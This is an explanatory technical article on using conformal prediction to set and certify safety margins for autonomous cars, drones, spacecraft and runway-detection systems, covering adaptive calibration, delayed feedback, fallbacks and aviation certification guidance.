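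Suppose the car can choose among eight actions, each with an actual clearance of 4 metres. The prediction errors are independent and normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 metre. A one-sided 95% margin is 1.645 metres, and it fails 5% of the time for an action picked at random. But a planner that picks the greatest predicted clearance picks the action with the largest over-prediction. The predicted clearance of that action averages 5.4 metres, while its actual clearance is 4. The margin fails whenever the largest error exceeds 1.645 metres, which happens 34% of the time with eight actions and 99% of the time with 100.

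The predictions in this example are unbiased, so the problem comes entirely from the selection. In general, the average of the highest estimate is at least as high as the highest of the estimates' individual averages, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls maximization bias. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) points out that even a model that performs well overall can overestimate a few cases, which are exactly the ones an optimiser selects.

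The example is a bad case because the actions are equally good and their errors are independent. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) notes that an error shared by all the candidates does not change which one is chosen. If the camera places the van a metre too far away for every action, the ranking stays the same and the margin fails only 5% of the time. Selection also matters less when one action is clearly better than the others.

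Engineers can correct for selection by calibrating on the actions that the planner chooses. This is straightforward if the margin doesn't affect the choice. For example, a planner that maximises predicted clearance makes the same choices with any margin, because subtracting the same margin from every prediction leaves the ranking unchanged. But many planners choose the fastest action whose predicted clearance passes a test. Changing the margin changes which actions pass, so the calibration data again depend on the margin they are used to set.

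Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a related correction for systems that single out certain cases, calibrating only on examples the same rule would have selected. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) defines the resulting guarantee as coverage conditional on selection. For the car, this could mean calibrating separately on moments when the planner would overtake. If the rule selects no calibration examples, the bound is infinite.

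With a simulator, a team can instead score each situation by the largest over-prediction among the candidate actions. The bound then covers whichever action the planner picks, although the margin can still affect which situations the car meets. The margin rises from 1.645 to 2.49 metres if eight candidate actions have independent errors, but doesn't rise if all eight share the same error.

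## Adjusting the bound during operation

A margin calibrated on finished runs stays fixed until the team collects more runs, but a car whose brakes fade on a long descent needs a larger margin within seconds. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the bound after every outcome, based only on whether the prediction missed. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced it for data whose distribution changes in unknown ways. The method doesn't need the guess about the size of the shift that offline robust margins require, but it enlarges the bound only after a miss.

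### The update rule and its long-run average

The car keeps its ranked list of scores but replaces the fixed α with a level α_t that changes over time. The margin is the score at quantile 1 − α_t, so a lower level gives a larger margin. After each outcome, the car updates the level:

α_next = α_t + η · (α − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the actual clearance was below the bound and 0 otherwise, and the designer chooses the step size η. With α = 5% and η = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.00475 and a correct prediction raises it by 0.00025, so one miss cancels out 19 correct predictions.

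If the level falls below 0, the bound becomes infinite and cannot miss, so the next update raises the level. If it rises above 1, every prediction counts as a miss, so the next update lowers it. The level therefore always stays between −η and 1 + η. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

average miss rate − α = (first level − last level) / (η · T)

Since the last level is confined to that range, the average differs from α by at most

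(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + η) / (η · T)

where α_1 is the first level. With η = 0.005 and a start at 0.05, this is about 19 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.9 after 10,000. At ten updates a second, those numbers of steps take 100 seconds and 17 minutes. The result holds for any sequence of outcomes, exchangeable or not.

Most of the 19 points cover the possibility of too few misses. The level starts only 0.05 above zero and can fall only slightly below it, so the number of misses never exceeds 5% of the steps by more than 11. That allows at most 60 misses in 1,000 steps. But this limit depends on the bound becoming infinite when the level is negative. No plan satisfies a constraint with an infinite margin, so the car's safety then depends on its fallback controller.

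Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on the daily volatility of twelve stocks, with η = 0.005. It performed well on all twelve. They presented results for four on which a fixed level clearly failed, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. With a larger η, the bound reacts faster but is less stable, and the best value depends on how quickly the data change. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), introduces a method that adapts to the size of the shift and also limits coverage errors over shorter periods, if coverage varies smoothly with the level.

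### What the average permits

If the level starts at 0.05, the car can miss 11 times in a row before the bound becomes infinite. At ten updates a second, this takes 1.1 seconds, during which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 22 metres. The margin grows with each miss, but until then it cannot exceed the largest score on the list, which may be far too small for the new conditions.

Such runs of misses can recur indefinitely. Suppose the list of scores is fixed and the car reaches a junction every 22 seconds. The bound fails for 1.1 seconds at each junction and holds for the remaining 20.9, which gives 11 misses in 220 predictions, or exactly 5%. The 209 correct predictions bring the level back to 0.05 by the time the car reaches the next junction, so it approaches every junction with the same inadequate margin.

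Bounds can also have the correct average coverage and still be useless at every step. For example, a bound that is infinite 95% of the time and too tight to hold the rest of the time has 95% coverage. The rule behaves much like this if η is too large. With η = 1, one miss at a level of 0.05 makes the bound infinite for the next 18 steps. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) explains that the long-run guarantee comes from the update rule, not from how the method constructs its prediction sets. The guarantee would hold even if the model's predictions were random numbers.

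A team should therefore also measure coverage over short periods. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) reports the largest deviation from the target miss rate in any window of 100 or 250 consecutive predictions. In the junction example, the miss rate is 11% in the worst window of 100 predictions but 100% in the worst window of 11. For a car, the window should be no longer than the time in which a bad margin could cause a crash.

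### Weighting misses by their cost

The standard update is the same for a 10-centimetre overshoot and a crash. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, replace the miss in the update with a loss:

loss = miss · (1 + β · cost)

The cost is zero while the system is in the safe set and rises to at most 1 as it moves further outside. The designer chooses β, and setting it to zero gives the standard rule.

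By the same argument as before, the average loss approaches α in the long run. The controller accepts an action only if the predicted barrier value h is at least the margin, so if the actual value is negative, the prediction was off by more than the margin. Every violation adds at least 1 to the total loss, so violations can occur at most a fraction α of the time. Each violation also adds β times its cost, so the average cost is at most α/β. With α = 0.1 and β = 100, violations occur at most 10% of the time and the average cost is at most 0.001.

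The extra term makes the response to a serious violation much faster. With α = 0.1, β = 100 and η = 0.01, an ordinary miss lowers the level by 0.009, but a violation with a cost of 0.05 lowers it by 0.059. If the level starts at 0.1, two such violations raise the margin to its maximum, which would take 12 ordinary misses. A violation with the maximum cost of 1 keeps the margin at its maximum for about 900 steps.

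Both limits assume that some action always satisfies the constraint, whatever the margin. Wu and colleagues argue that a recovery policy such as emergency braking ensures this, but braking does not always satisfy the constraint. As in the earlier queue example, a car can be standing still behind a van and fail the test, and this is most likely when the margin is at its maximum.

The update also behaves wrongly when no action passes. If the model correctly predicts that the car will leave the safe set, there is no miss, so the loss is zero however severe the violation is. The margin then shrinks. Multiplying the cost by the miss makes sense only while the feasibility assumption holds.

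Their score is the absolute error, but the argument for both limits would also work with a one-sided score.

### Is the improvement due to the cost term?

Wu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated systems. One was MountainCar, in which a car must keep its speed and position within limits while being rewarded for going fast. The engine gradually weakens, and random disturbances change every five steps. The table gives results for 10,000 steps with β = 100. Costs and task scores are in thousandths, with the sign of the task score reversed so that higher is better.

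| α | Violations, standard | Violations, cost-aware | Cost, standard | Cost, cost-aware | Task score, standard | Task score, cost-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.37% | 4.85% | 20.81 | 4.10 | 2.17 | 2.02 |
| 40% | 18.94% | 4.21% | 16.75 | 3.27 | 2.15 | 1.98 |
| 30% | 14.67% | 3.29% | 12.60 | 2.44 | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| 20% | 10.45% | 2.41% | 8.15 | 1.62 | 2.10 | 1.83 |
| 10% | 5.98% | 1.53% | 3.76 | 0.79 | 2.06 | 1.91 |
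| 1% | 0.89% | 0.30% | 0.23 | 0.07 | 1.94 | 1.88 |

At α = 10%, the cost-aware method cut violations from 5.98% to 1.53% and the average cost by almost four fifths. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the cost-sensitive update. But α does not mean the same thing in both methods. In the standard method it is the long-run miss rate, while in the cost-aware method it is a budget for misses and costs together. The long-run miss rate of the cost-aware method is therefore

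α − β · average cost

which is only about 2% when α is 10%. The comparison is between a 10% miss rate and a 2% miss rate, and the standard method would also have fewer violations with a stricter target.

Much of the gain appears to come from the stricter target. With α = 1%, the standard method had 0.89% violations, a cost of 0.23 and a task score of 1.94, all better than the cost-aware method at α = 10%. Interpolating between the standard method's last two rows in the table gives 1.53% violations at an α of about 2.1%, with a cost of about 0.67, slightly below the cost-aware method's 0.79 at the same violation rate.

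The cost-aware method did not clearly make violations less severe either. At α = 50% it had fewer violations than the standard method at α = 10%, but the average cost per violation was about a third higher.

These figures come from a single random seed, so small differences in the task score mean little. The cost-aware method scored worse at α = 20% than at 10%, although a larger budget should let the car go faster.

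Experimenters could settle the question by adjusting the standard method's α to match the cost-aware method's violation rate at each of its settings, then comparing costs and task scores over many seeds. Any remaining difference in cost could not be due to fewer violations. The tests should include a system where a few errors are far more harmful than the rest, because weighting by cost could help most there.

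### Adjusting the decision itself

The idea of letting a loss drive the update is older. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, did without prediction sets and adjusted a parameter λ of the decision:

λ_next = λ + η · (ε − loss)

Here ε is the tolerated average loss, and a higher λ makes the system more aggressive. For the car, λ could be the speed at which it approaches obstacles. A prediction error that does not worsen the outcome causes no loss, so it does not make the car more cautious.

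The average loss after t steps is at most

ε + ((λ_1 − λ_safe)/η + K) / t

This requires the system to be "eventually safe", meaning that if λ stays at or below some value λ_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most ε. A car that needs two seconds to slow down can have K = 20 at ten steps a second, whereas earlier methods required K = 1. This assumption replaces the infinite bound in the standard rule, but it is harder to check because it concerns the real car's behaviour.

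In one test, a simulated robot had to cross an area full of pedestrians whose movements came from drone footage. The parameter controlled how strongly the planner avoided people, and the target was an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person. The method reached the goal in 16 to 20 seconds and avoided collisions at three of four step sizes. A planner that avoided prediction sets from adaptive conformal inference took 25 to 27 seconds and had a collision at every step size. An unexpected movement by a distant pedestrian could make the prediction sets so large that the robot stopped, and people sometimes walked into it.

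The results also show that the target, an average distance of 2 metres, was too weak. The new method averaged 3.3 metres in the run where it had a collision, and an aggressive planner that ignored people averaged 4.1 metres and also had a collision. Both averages exceeded the target because time spent far from everyone offset the moments when the robot was too close. A loss of 1 whenever the distance fell below 2 metres would have been more relevant to safety.

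A guarantee on the average error rate suits a factory better than a robot moving among pedestrians, because a factory can make up for a bad minute with a good one. In another example, the method set the speed of a conveyor belt to keep a robot's failed grasps to at most 5% of items. It met this target and matched the throughput of a controller that knew the failure rates in advance.

### Adjusting when a safety filter takes over

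*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the standard rule to robots that rely on camera images. A neural network estimates how safe a proposed action is, and a learned safe policy takes over when the estimate is below a threshold. The filter raises this threshold by a margin to allow for errors in the estimate. After each step, it recalculates the safety value from the new image. The score is the amount by which the earlier estimate was too high, or zero if it was not, so only overestimates of safety increase the margin.

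The filter was tested on a simulated car that had to reach goals among fixed and movable obstacles. Each result is an average over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Filter | Steps with an unsafe value | Steps under the safe policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | – | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, α = 40% | 44 | 416 | 1.3 |
| Adaptive, α = 10% | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

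At α = 40%, the adaptive filter had less than a third as many unsafe steps as the fixed one, even though it used the safe policy slightly less. The improvement therefore comes from switching at better moments rather than more often. The evidence for this is weaker in a simpler driving test. Under familiar conditions, the adaptive filter eliminated unsafe steps but used the safe policy more than twice as often as the fixed one, so a higher fixed threshold might have done as well.

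The guarantee applies to the learned safety value, not to collisions, and the unsafe steps in the table are also identified using that value. If the network overestimates safety by a similar amount before and after a step, the score stays near zero and the filter does not become more cautious. Huriot and colleagues call the result a soft guarantee and do not claim that the safe policy is actually safe.

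### Outcomes that arrive late

The standard rule needs the outcome of each prediction before it sets the next bound. But the car predicts its clearance two seconds ahead, ten times a second, so each outcome arrives 20 steps after the prediction.

El Halabi and Brandt analyse a rule in which each outcome adjusts the level that produced it, and the car then uses the new level for its next prediction. The car therefore cycles through 20 separate levels and updates each one every two seconds. The limit on the average error becomes 20 times as large, or 38 points after 10,000 steps, and takes 200,000 steps, about five and a half hours of driving, to fall to 1.9 points. Each level can also miss 11 times before its bound becomes infinite, so the car could miss 220 times in a row over 22 seconds.

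The alternative is to keep a single level and update it whenever an outcome arrives. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) shows that the level can overshoot its normal range by an amount proportional to the delay. If every prediction with a finite bound misses, the car's bound becomes infinite after about three seconds instead of 22. By then the car has made 30 bad predictions, and the outcomes that have not yet arrived push the level down to about −0.09. The bound stays infinite for about 39 seconds, even if conditions return to normal immediately.

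Late feedback is useful only if errors persist for longer than the delay. El Halabi and Brandt therefore divide the delay by the time over which past errors remain informative. With a two-second delay, if the correlation between the car's errors falls to 37% of its value every half second, this ratio is 4 and only 2% of the correlation remains when the feedback arrives. Errors caused by worn brakes persist for months, so the same delay hardly matters for them. In simulations, the ratio predicted performance well when successive errors were correlated, but less well when only their typical size changed over time.

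Some planners avoid waiting for errors that are still unknown by using the errors of earlier predictions instead. In *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2024) do this in a forerunner of their barrier-based controller and acknowledge that it gives no definite coverage guarantee.

### Errors that no sensor measures

Sometimes the system cannot check a prediction even afterwards. For example, a drone's controller may need a bound on the acceleration caused by wind and other effects missing from its model. If the drone measures its position and velocity but not its acceleration, it cannot observe the model's error directly.

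*Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) measures the accumulated effect of model error. At each step, the method looks back over a period as long as the planning horizon. For every interval within that period, it compares the actual change in state with the change the model predicts. The largest discrepancy is the score.

The controller still needs a bound on the disturbance at each moment, so they assume that the disturbance changes by at most L per second. A disturbance of size d must then take at least d/L seconds to build up or die away. If the horizon is at least that long, the accumulated discrepancy is at least d²/(2L), the area of a triangle with height d and base d/L. When the discrepancy is at most q, it follows that

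d ≤ √(2 · L · q)

For example, if L is 4 metres per second cubed and q is 0.125 metres per second, the disturbance is at most 1 metre per second squared. A similar formula applies to shorter horizons.

A plan's score is available only at the end of its horizon, so the method keeps one threshold for each step of the horizon and updates them in turn. It adjusts each threshold directly, raising it by η(1 − α) after a miss and lowering it by ηα otherwise, so a miss never makes the bound jump to infinity. In the long run, the disturbance bound holds from start to end in a fraction 1 − α of the horizons. This implies safety only if the controller can always find a feasible plan with the current margin.

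In a five-second simulation, a quadcopter had to fly through a narrow gap in changing wind, with a coverage target of 90%.

| Source of the bound | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New method, with a model that learns in flight | 98.77% | Passed through the gap |
| New method, with a frozen model | 94.0% | Margin too wide for the gap |
| Disturbance observer | 50% | Hit an obstacle |

The new method helped the quadcopter estimate its model's accuracy. When the model stopped learning, its errors grew and the margin grew with them. The larger margin prevented the flight but kept the bound valid.

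The test provides little evidence about the long-run guarantee. It ran for five seconds at 20 steps a second, or 100 steps, so each of the ten thresholds was updated about ten times, and the starting values probably strongly influenced coverage. The simulation also added random noise to the wind force, which breaks the assumption that the disturbance changes at a limited rate.

Because the horizons overlap, a single strong gust falls within about ten consecutive horizons and can make the bound fail in all of them. At 90% coverage, the 10% miss rate therefore allows one such gust every 100 steps, or every five seconds.

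### Feedback that disappears

A controller's caution can prevent it from collecting the data that would show whether the caution was necessary. For example, if a car's margin for overtaking is too large, it stays behind the van ahead and never measures how much clearance it would have had. Counting this as a correct prediction reduces the margin without evidence, but leaving it out of the update can keep the margin so large that the car never overtakes again.

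Using one level for all actions avoids the deadlock, but easy predictions can then undo the adjustment made after a miss. After a miss while overtaking, 19 correct predictions return the level to its earlier value. A car waiting in a queue makes that many in 1.9 seconds, so it starts its next overtaking manoeuvre with the same margin as before the miss.

The outcomes a cautious controller fails to observe are mainly those of actions it considered dangerous. Most research on incomplete feedback deals with easier cases. In *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), the algorithm sees the true answer only when its prediction set contains that answer, so it still learns whether the set was right. Other work assumes that feedback arrives intermittently, with probabilities that do not depend on the algorithm.

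*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that never observes the outcome of any prediction it uses. In each round, the system either issues a prediction set or obtains the correct answer, for example by deferring to a human. It chooses at random when to obtain an answer, so the answers are representative of all rounds, and it gives each one extra weight to account for the rounds without an answer. Over T rounds, it obtains answers in a fraction T^(−1/3) of them on average, and the shortfall in coverage shrinks at the same rate.

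That rate is slow for a safety guarantee. Over a million rounds, or 28 hours at ten rounds a second, the system asks in 1% of rounds. With 100 candidate thresholds, the theorem allows a shortfall of about 5.3 percentage points, counting the rounds spent asking as misses, so even the most cautious setting guarantees only 94.7% coverage. Over a billion rounds, the shortfall would fall to about half a percentage point.

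When the bound forbids a car from overtaking, no one can tell it how much clearance it would have had afterwards. To find out, it would have to overtake at random moments despite the bound, which might be acceptable on a test track but not on a public road. The guarantee also assumes that the algorithm's choices do not affect the data, but other drivers respond to what the car does.

Designers can avoid part of the problem by having the car predict quantities that it will observe whatever it does. For example, the car can predict where the van will be in two seconds and use that position to calculate the clearance for each possible action. It can then check the prediction even if it decides not to overtake. In that case, the check doesn't cover errors in the car's own motion while overtaking or the van's reaction to being overtaken, so those need separate tests.

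## Using the guarantee in a certification case

A team that has done all these tests still has to convince somebody outside it that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A certification case is the structured argument for that claim, with its evidence. Conformal prediction can support only part of that argument. The rest has to come from hazard analysis, proofs about the controller, brake tests and records of how people use the car.

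### A sample argument for the car

Suppose a team wants approval for daytime driving in one city at up to 20 metres per second. Its argument might look like this:

| Link | What the team states | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The car hits something ahead because it held its speed when it should have braked | Hazard analysis |
| Claim | Clearance falls below 2 metres in at most 1 drive in 10,000, with 95% confidence | The links below, taken together |
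| Calibrated bound | The safety margin is 2.8 metres, the largest over-prediction in 999 recorded drives | Conformal prediction |
| Test evidence | In 368 new drives with this margin and frozen software, no over-prediction exceeded 2.8 metres, so at most 1% of drives will contain one that does (97.5% confidence) | A count of independent drives |
| Safe control | If the margin holds throughout a drive, clearance stays at 2 metres or more | A proof about the planner, software checks, brake tests |
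| Monitor and fallback | If the margin fails, a separate radar notices and full braking still keeps 2 metres of clearance at least 99% of the time (97.5% confidence) | 368 staged misses without a failure |
| Assumptions | Future drives resemble the test drives, and real misses resemble the staged ones | Route and weather records, engineering judgement, monitoring in service |

The claim follows by multiplication, since 1% of 1% is 1 in 10,000. Each of the two limits has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least 95% confidence. The number 368 is the smallest n for which 0.99^n is no more than 2.5%.

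The safe-control link has no percentage because the argument treats it as certain, so any failure in that link adds directly to the total. If the brakes fail in one drive in 5,000 and the fallback relies on the same brakes, the claim is false however good the margin is.

The team uses conformal prediction to choose the margin, but it needs the 368 new drives to certify the result because the margin changes how the car drives. The calibration mainly determines how likely the car is to pass. If the new drives are exchangeable with the 999 old ones, the car passes whenever the largest of all 1,367 worst errors comes from an old drive, which has a probability of 999/1,367, or 73%. With only 99 calibration drives, the minimum for a 1% miss rate, the probability would be 21%.

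The test drives can also serve as conformal calibration data with a pass/fail score. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) uses such a score for controllers that must reach a target and avoid obstacles. Each calibration example is a whole trajectory, independent of the others, that scores 0 if it passes the safety check. By the ranking argument, if all n trajectories pass, the bound on the next score is 0, with coverage of at least n/(n + 1), which is 99.7% for 368 drives. A certification case should still use the 99% in the table, because it applies to this particular car with 97.5% confidence, while the 99.7% is an average over possible test campaigns.

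### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor can find most of the weak points by asking for a few records:

- One score per independent episode, with the rule by which the team selected the episodes. Fifty clips from the same drive count once.
- Dangerous-side misses for each condition, such as rain, junctions and overtaking, together with the number of drives in each.
- The size of every miss and what the car did next.
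- Version records proving that the model, policy, planner, margin and monitor stayed frozen from the first test drive to the last. As Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues showed, a margin calibrated under one controller can fail in every run of the next.
- All test campaigns, including those the car failed.
- The recalibration rules, which should state what triggers a new calibration, which data it may use, who approves it and how many fresh drives must follow.

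The number of drives in each condition matters because a record without misses is weak evidence when there are few drives. Suppose 12 of the 368 drives were in rain and none of them contained a miss. With 95% confidence, this shows only that fewer than about 22% of rainy drives will contain one. The team can record more drives in rain or limit the approval to dry roads.

The recalibration rules also need a way to detect that conditions have changed. One option is a conformal martingale, which works like a running bet that new data no longer resemble the calibration data. The stake starts at 1 and grows when new scores are surprising. If nothing has changed, the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs, so a team can set a false-alarm rate for the whole life of the car. *WATCH*, presented at ICML 2025, builds on this idea. It detected harmful shifts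 faster than direct tracking of standard risk measures, and it helps diagnose whether the inputs changed or the relationship between inputs and outcomes did. It also adapts to mild changes to avoid needless alarms, so an assessor should ask which changes the monitor will absorb without raising an alarm.

If the bound itself adjusts during driving, the assessor also needs miss rates over short windows, not just a long-run average.

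### How rare a failure can tests rule out?

The usual target for a catastrophic failure in large aircraft is one in a billion flight hours. If an authority wanted a conformal margin that fails in at most one drive in a billion, the minimum-sample formula would require 999,999,999 independent drives for the margin to be finite.

Testing the finished car directly is no easier. If each test fails with probability p, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives

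n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n. If one test hour counts as one independent test, the limit leads to these requirements:

| Permitted failure rate | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time with 1,000 cars driving day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 4 months |
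| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340 years |

A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the last row would then take more than 500 years. Any change to the software restarts the count.

A team could instead fit a curve to its largest errors and extrapolate, but the result depends on the assumed shape of the tail. In the earlier comparison of normal and heavy-tailed errors, the margins for a 1% miss rate differed by only 30 centimetres, which a team could easily fail to detect in a few hundred drives. For a miss rate of one in a billion, the margin is 6 metres if errors are normal and about 600 metres if they are heavy-tailed.

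### How a fallback lowers the requirement

With the fallback, 368 drives and 368 staged misses are enough to support the sample claim of 1 in 10,000, which would otherwise require 29,956 drives in which clearance never fell below 2 metres.

Engineers call this combination of learned controller, monitor and verified fallback a Simplex architecture. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), its purpose is to limit the learned controller's authority to conditions in which the assumptions behind it still hold, not to make the controller fully verifiable.

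The saving depends on which fallback failure rate the team uses. The probability that both layers fail is

P(miss) · P(fallback fails, given a miss)

The second factor is the probability that the fallback fails given a miss. It equals the fallback's overall failure rate only if a miss makes a fallback failure no more likely, and that assumption needs evidence.

Suppose a team tests its fallback on ordinary drives and finds that it fails in 1% of them. Misses also occur in 1% of drives. But 2% of drives are on ice. On those drives, the margin fails 30% of the time because the car slides farther than predicted, and the fallback fails 30% of the time because the brakes grip badly. Even if the two failures are independent on any given road, both happen in about 1 drive in 550, which is 18 times the 1 in 10,000 that multiplying the two overall rates gives. In the worst case, the fallback fails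 in exactly the drives that contain a miss, and the combined rate is 1 in 100.

The sample argument avoids this assumption by starting every fallback trial from a miss. That measures the right quantity, but real misses are rare. At a miss rate of 1%, a team would need about 36,800 drives to collect 368 misses, more than the 29,956 needed to test the claim directly. The team therefore saves drives only by staging the misses, and it needs evidence that staged misses resemble real ones. For example, results from misses staged only on dry asphalt do not apply to ice.

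A formal proof about the fallback has similar limits. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) describes a way to prove that a safety controller always brings a vehicle back to a lower-risk situation within a given number of time steps. At a simulated pedestrian crossing, the controller always did this within five steps, but not within four. After a change to one of the bounds that define the risk levels, five steps were no longer enough. The guarantee also no longer held when the model allowed for faults in the pedestrian sensor, at assumed rates of 33% or 50%.

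The last result matters for independence. If a faulty camera causes the over-prediction and the fallback uses the same camera, a proof that assumes a working camera does not apply when it is needed. The radar in the sample argument removes that shared cause, but the learned controller and the fallback still depend on the same tyres.

Errors in a model also carry over to proofs based on it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) presents a Simplex design that had to keep a system within 1 metre of its path. The fallback took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. The theory held in simulation, but physical tests revealed dynamics missing from the model, so the design needed a different prediction horizon for extra margin.

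### How long an adapting controller may keep control

Some learned controllers can adapt to a fault, but a strict monitor may not give them enough time. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) reports this problem in a simulated spacecraft whose controller inferred actuator faults while flying. The controller recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator's effect and 94.4% of faults that changed its strength. The best conventional adaptive controller recovered from 55% of the strength faults. But a safety shield that switched to a safe hold and stayed there could still suppress the learned controller.

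The solution was a recovery deadline set by split conformal prediction. In its simplest form, such a deadline works as follows:

1. Record how long the controller took to recover in each of 199 held-out episodes in which it did recover.
2. For α = 5%, take the 190th shortest time as the deadline.
3. After a fault, leave the controller in charge until the deadline.
4. If it has not recovered by then, hand over to the fallback.

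By the usual ranking argument, at most 5% of recoveries take longer than the deadline, so the shield interrupts at most 5% of the controllers that would have recovered. The guarantee limits needless interventions, but it does not ensure that the spacecraft can survive until the deadline, which depends on the physics of the spacecraft.

Shojaei therefore combined the deadline with a shield that enforces nine rules written in temporal logic. A model checker, a program that proves properties of a design, verified that the shield's predictions were sound. With the conformal deadline, the controller remained "94.5% autonomous", and the shield still caught the cases in which the controller failed to recover.

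The same division of labour would suit a car. Suppose a pothole bends the steering, the controller has to learn to compensate, and the calibrated deadline is 0.8 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 16 metres before the deadline and needs another 27 metres to stop with the required clearance. The controller can use the full 0.8 seconds only if the nearest obstacle is at least 43 metres away. If the obstacle is 35 metres away, the monitor has to start braking after 0.4 seconds, regardless of the recovery statistics.

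Unfamiliar faults weaken the statistical part. On faults outside the training range, a retrained version of Shojaei's controller recovered only 57% to 67% of the time, and four times as much data from within the range made it worse. Recovery times for such faults are not exchangeable with the calibration times, so the 5% limit on needless interventions no longer holds. The timer still runs out, so as long as the fallback is safe and the hard limit is correct, an invalid deadline reduces autonomy without compromising safety.

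### Runway detection

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more concrete tests of conformal prediction for a safety-related function. It studies landing systems that find the runway in a camera image, crop the image to a box around it, locate the runway's corners and calculate the aircraft's position from them. The dangerous error is a box that cuts off part of the runway, because the position estimate becomes unreliable when fewer than three corners are visible.

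Their scores are one-sided. The score for each side of the box is the distance the runway extends beyond that side, and it is negative if the runway stops short of it. They calibrated the four sides separately, allowing each a miss rate of α/4, and enlarged every new box by the resulting margins. One version added a fixed number of pixels, and the other added a proportion of the box's size.

Two runway detectors were trained on 11,546 synthetic images and validated on 2,886 more, with 2,315 real and synthetic images kept for testing. The target was 70% coverage, meaning the enlarged box should contain the whole runway at least 70% of the time.

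| Detector | Enlargement | Coverage | Average enlargement per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | Fixed | 77.06% | 8.76 pixels |
| YOLOv5 | Proportional | 75.88% | 12.18 pixels |
| YOLOv6 | Fixed | 75.73% | 7.03 pixels |
| YOLOv6 | Proportional | 73.93% | 9.89 pixels |

All four exceeded the target, which Zouzou and colleagues attribute to splitting α over the four sides. They ran the conformal experiments on about 460 images, a fifth of the test set, so differences of a point or two between the versions could be due to chance.

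The most useful result is that the usual accuracy measure barely reflected the dangerous error, a box that leaves out part of the runway. That measure counts a detection as correct if the box overlaps the runway enough, and the original detectors scored 97% and 98% on it. When the box also had to contain the whole runway, they scored about 1%. Enlarging the boxes by roughly 10 pixels per side raised this to between 53% and 57%.

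A 70% target is far from what a landing system would need, since it allows the box to cut off part of the runway in three images out of ten. Reaching 99.9% coverage with four separate corrections requires at least 3,999 calibration images, which is more than the test set contains. Using the largest of the four distances as a single score would reduce this minimum to 999. Both minimums are valid only if the images are independent, so for a guarantee about new airports, the minimum would have to be counted in airports rather than images. Coverage is also measured only on the boxes the detector produced, so a runway it missed completely does not lower the figure.

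Larger boxes also have a drawback, because corners are harder to locate precisely in a crop that is too wide. Zouzou and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on operating conditions matching the calibration data, and that their data had only one runway per image.

### What authorities ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* in March 2024. The guidance, which is not yet binding, sets out detailed expectations for machine learning systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Under objective LM-04, applicants should provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit how much worse a model may perform in operation than it did in development. Under objective LM-14, they should verify those bounds on test data.

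The guidance on LM-04 starts with bounds based on the complexity of the model, but notes that these are often too loose for neural networks. For a family of models with a complexity (VC dimension) of one million, trained on 100 million examples, its formula allows a gap of 23 percentage points between training error and true error at 95% confidence. The guidance also suggests a bound from a large separate test set, which does not depend on the model's complexity. With 10,000 independent test examples, Hoeffding's inequality limits the difference between the measured and true miss rates to 1.2 points.

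Like this alternative, conformal prediction needs only held-out data and does not depend on the model's complexity. But the guidance on LM-04 does not mention it, so an applicant would have to argue that a bound on prediction errors meets an objective written for a model's overall performance. The natural approach is to use the calibration data for LM-04 and separate test drives for LM-14, as in the sample argument.

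Two other requirements affect conformal methods directly. For safety-related applications, the test data must share no examples with the training and validation data, and should ideally be real. If the team changes the model after a poor test result, it may need a new test set. EASA also will not accept systems capable of online learning at this stage. Adaptive conformal inference leaves the model frozen but changes the bound, and therefore the system's behaviour, in response to new data. It is unclear whether that counts as online learning, and an applicant should settle the question before designing a system around the method.

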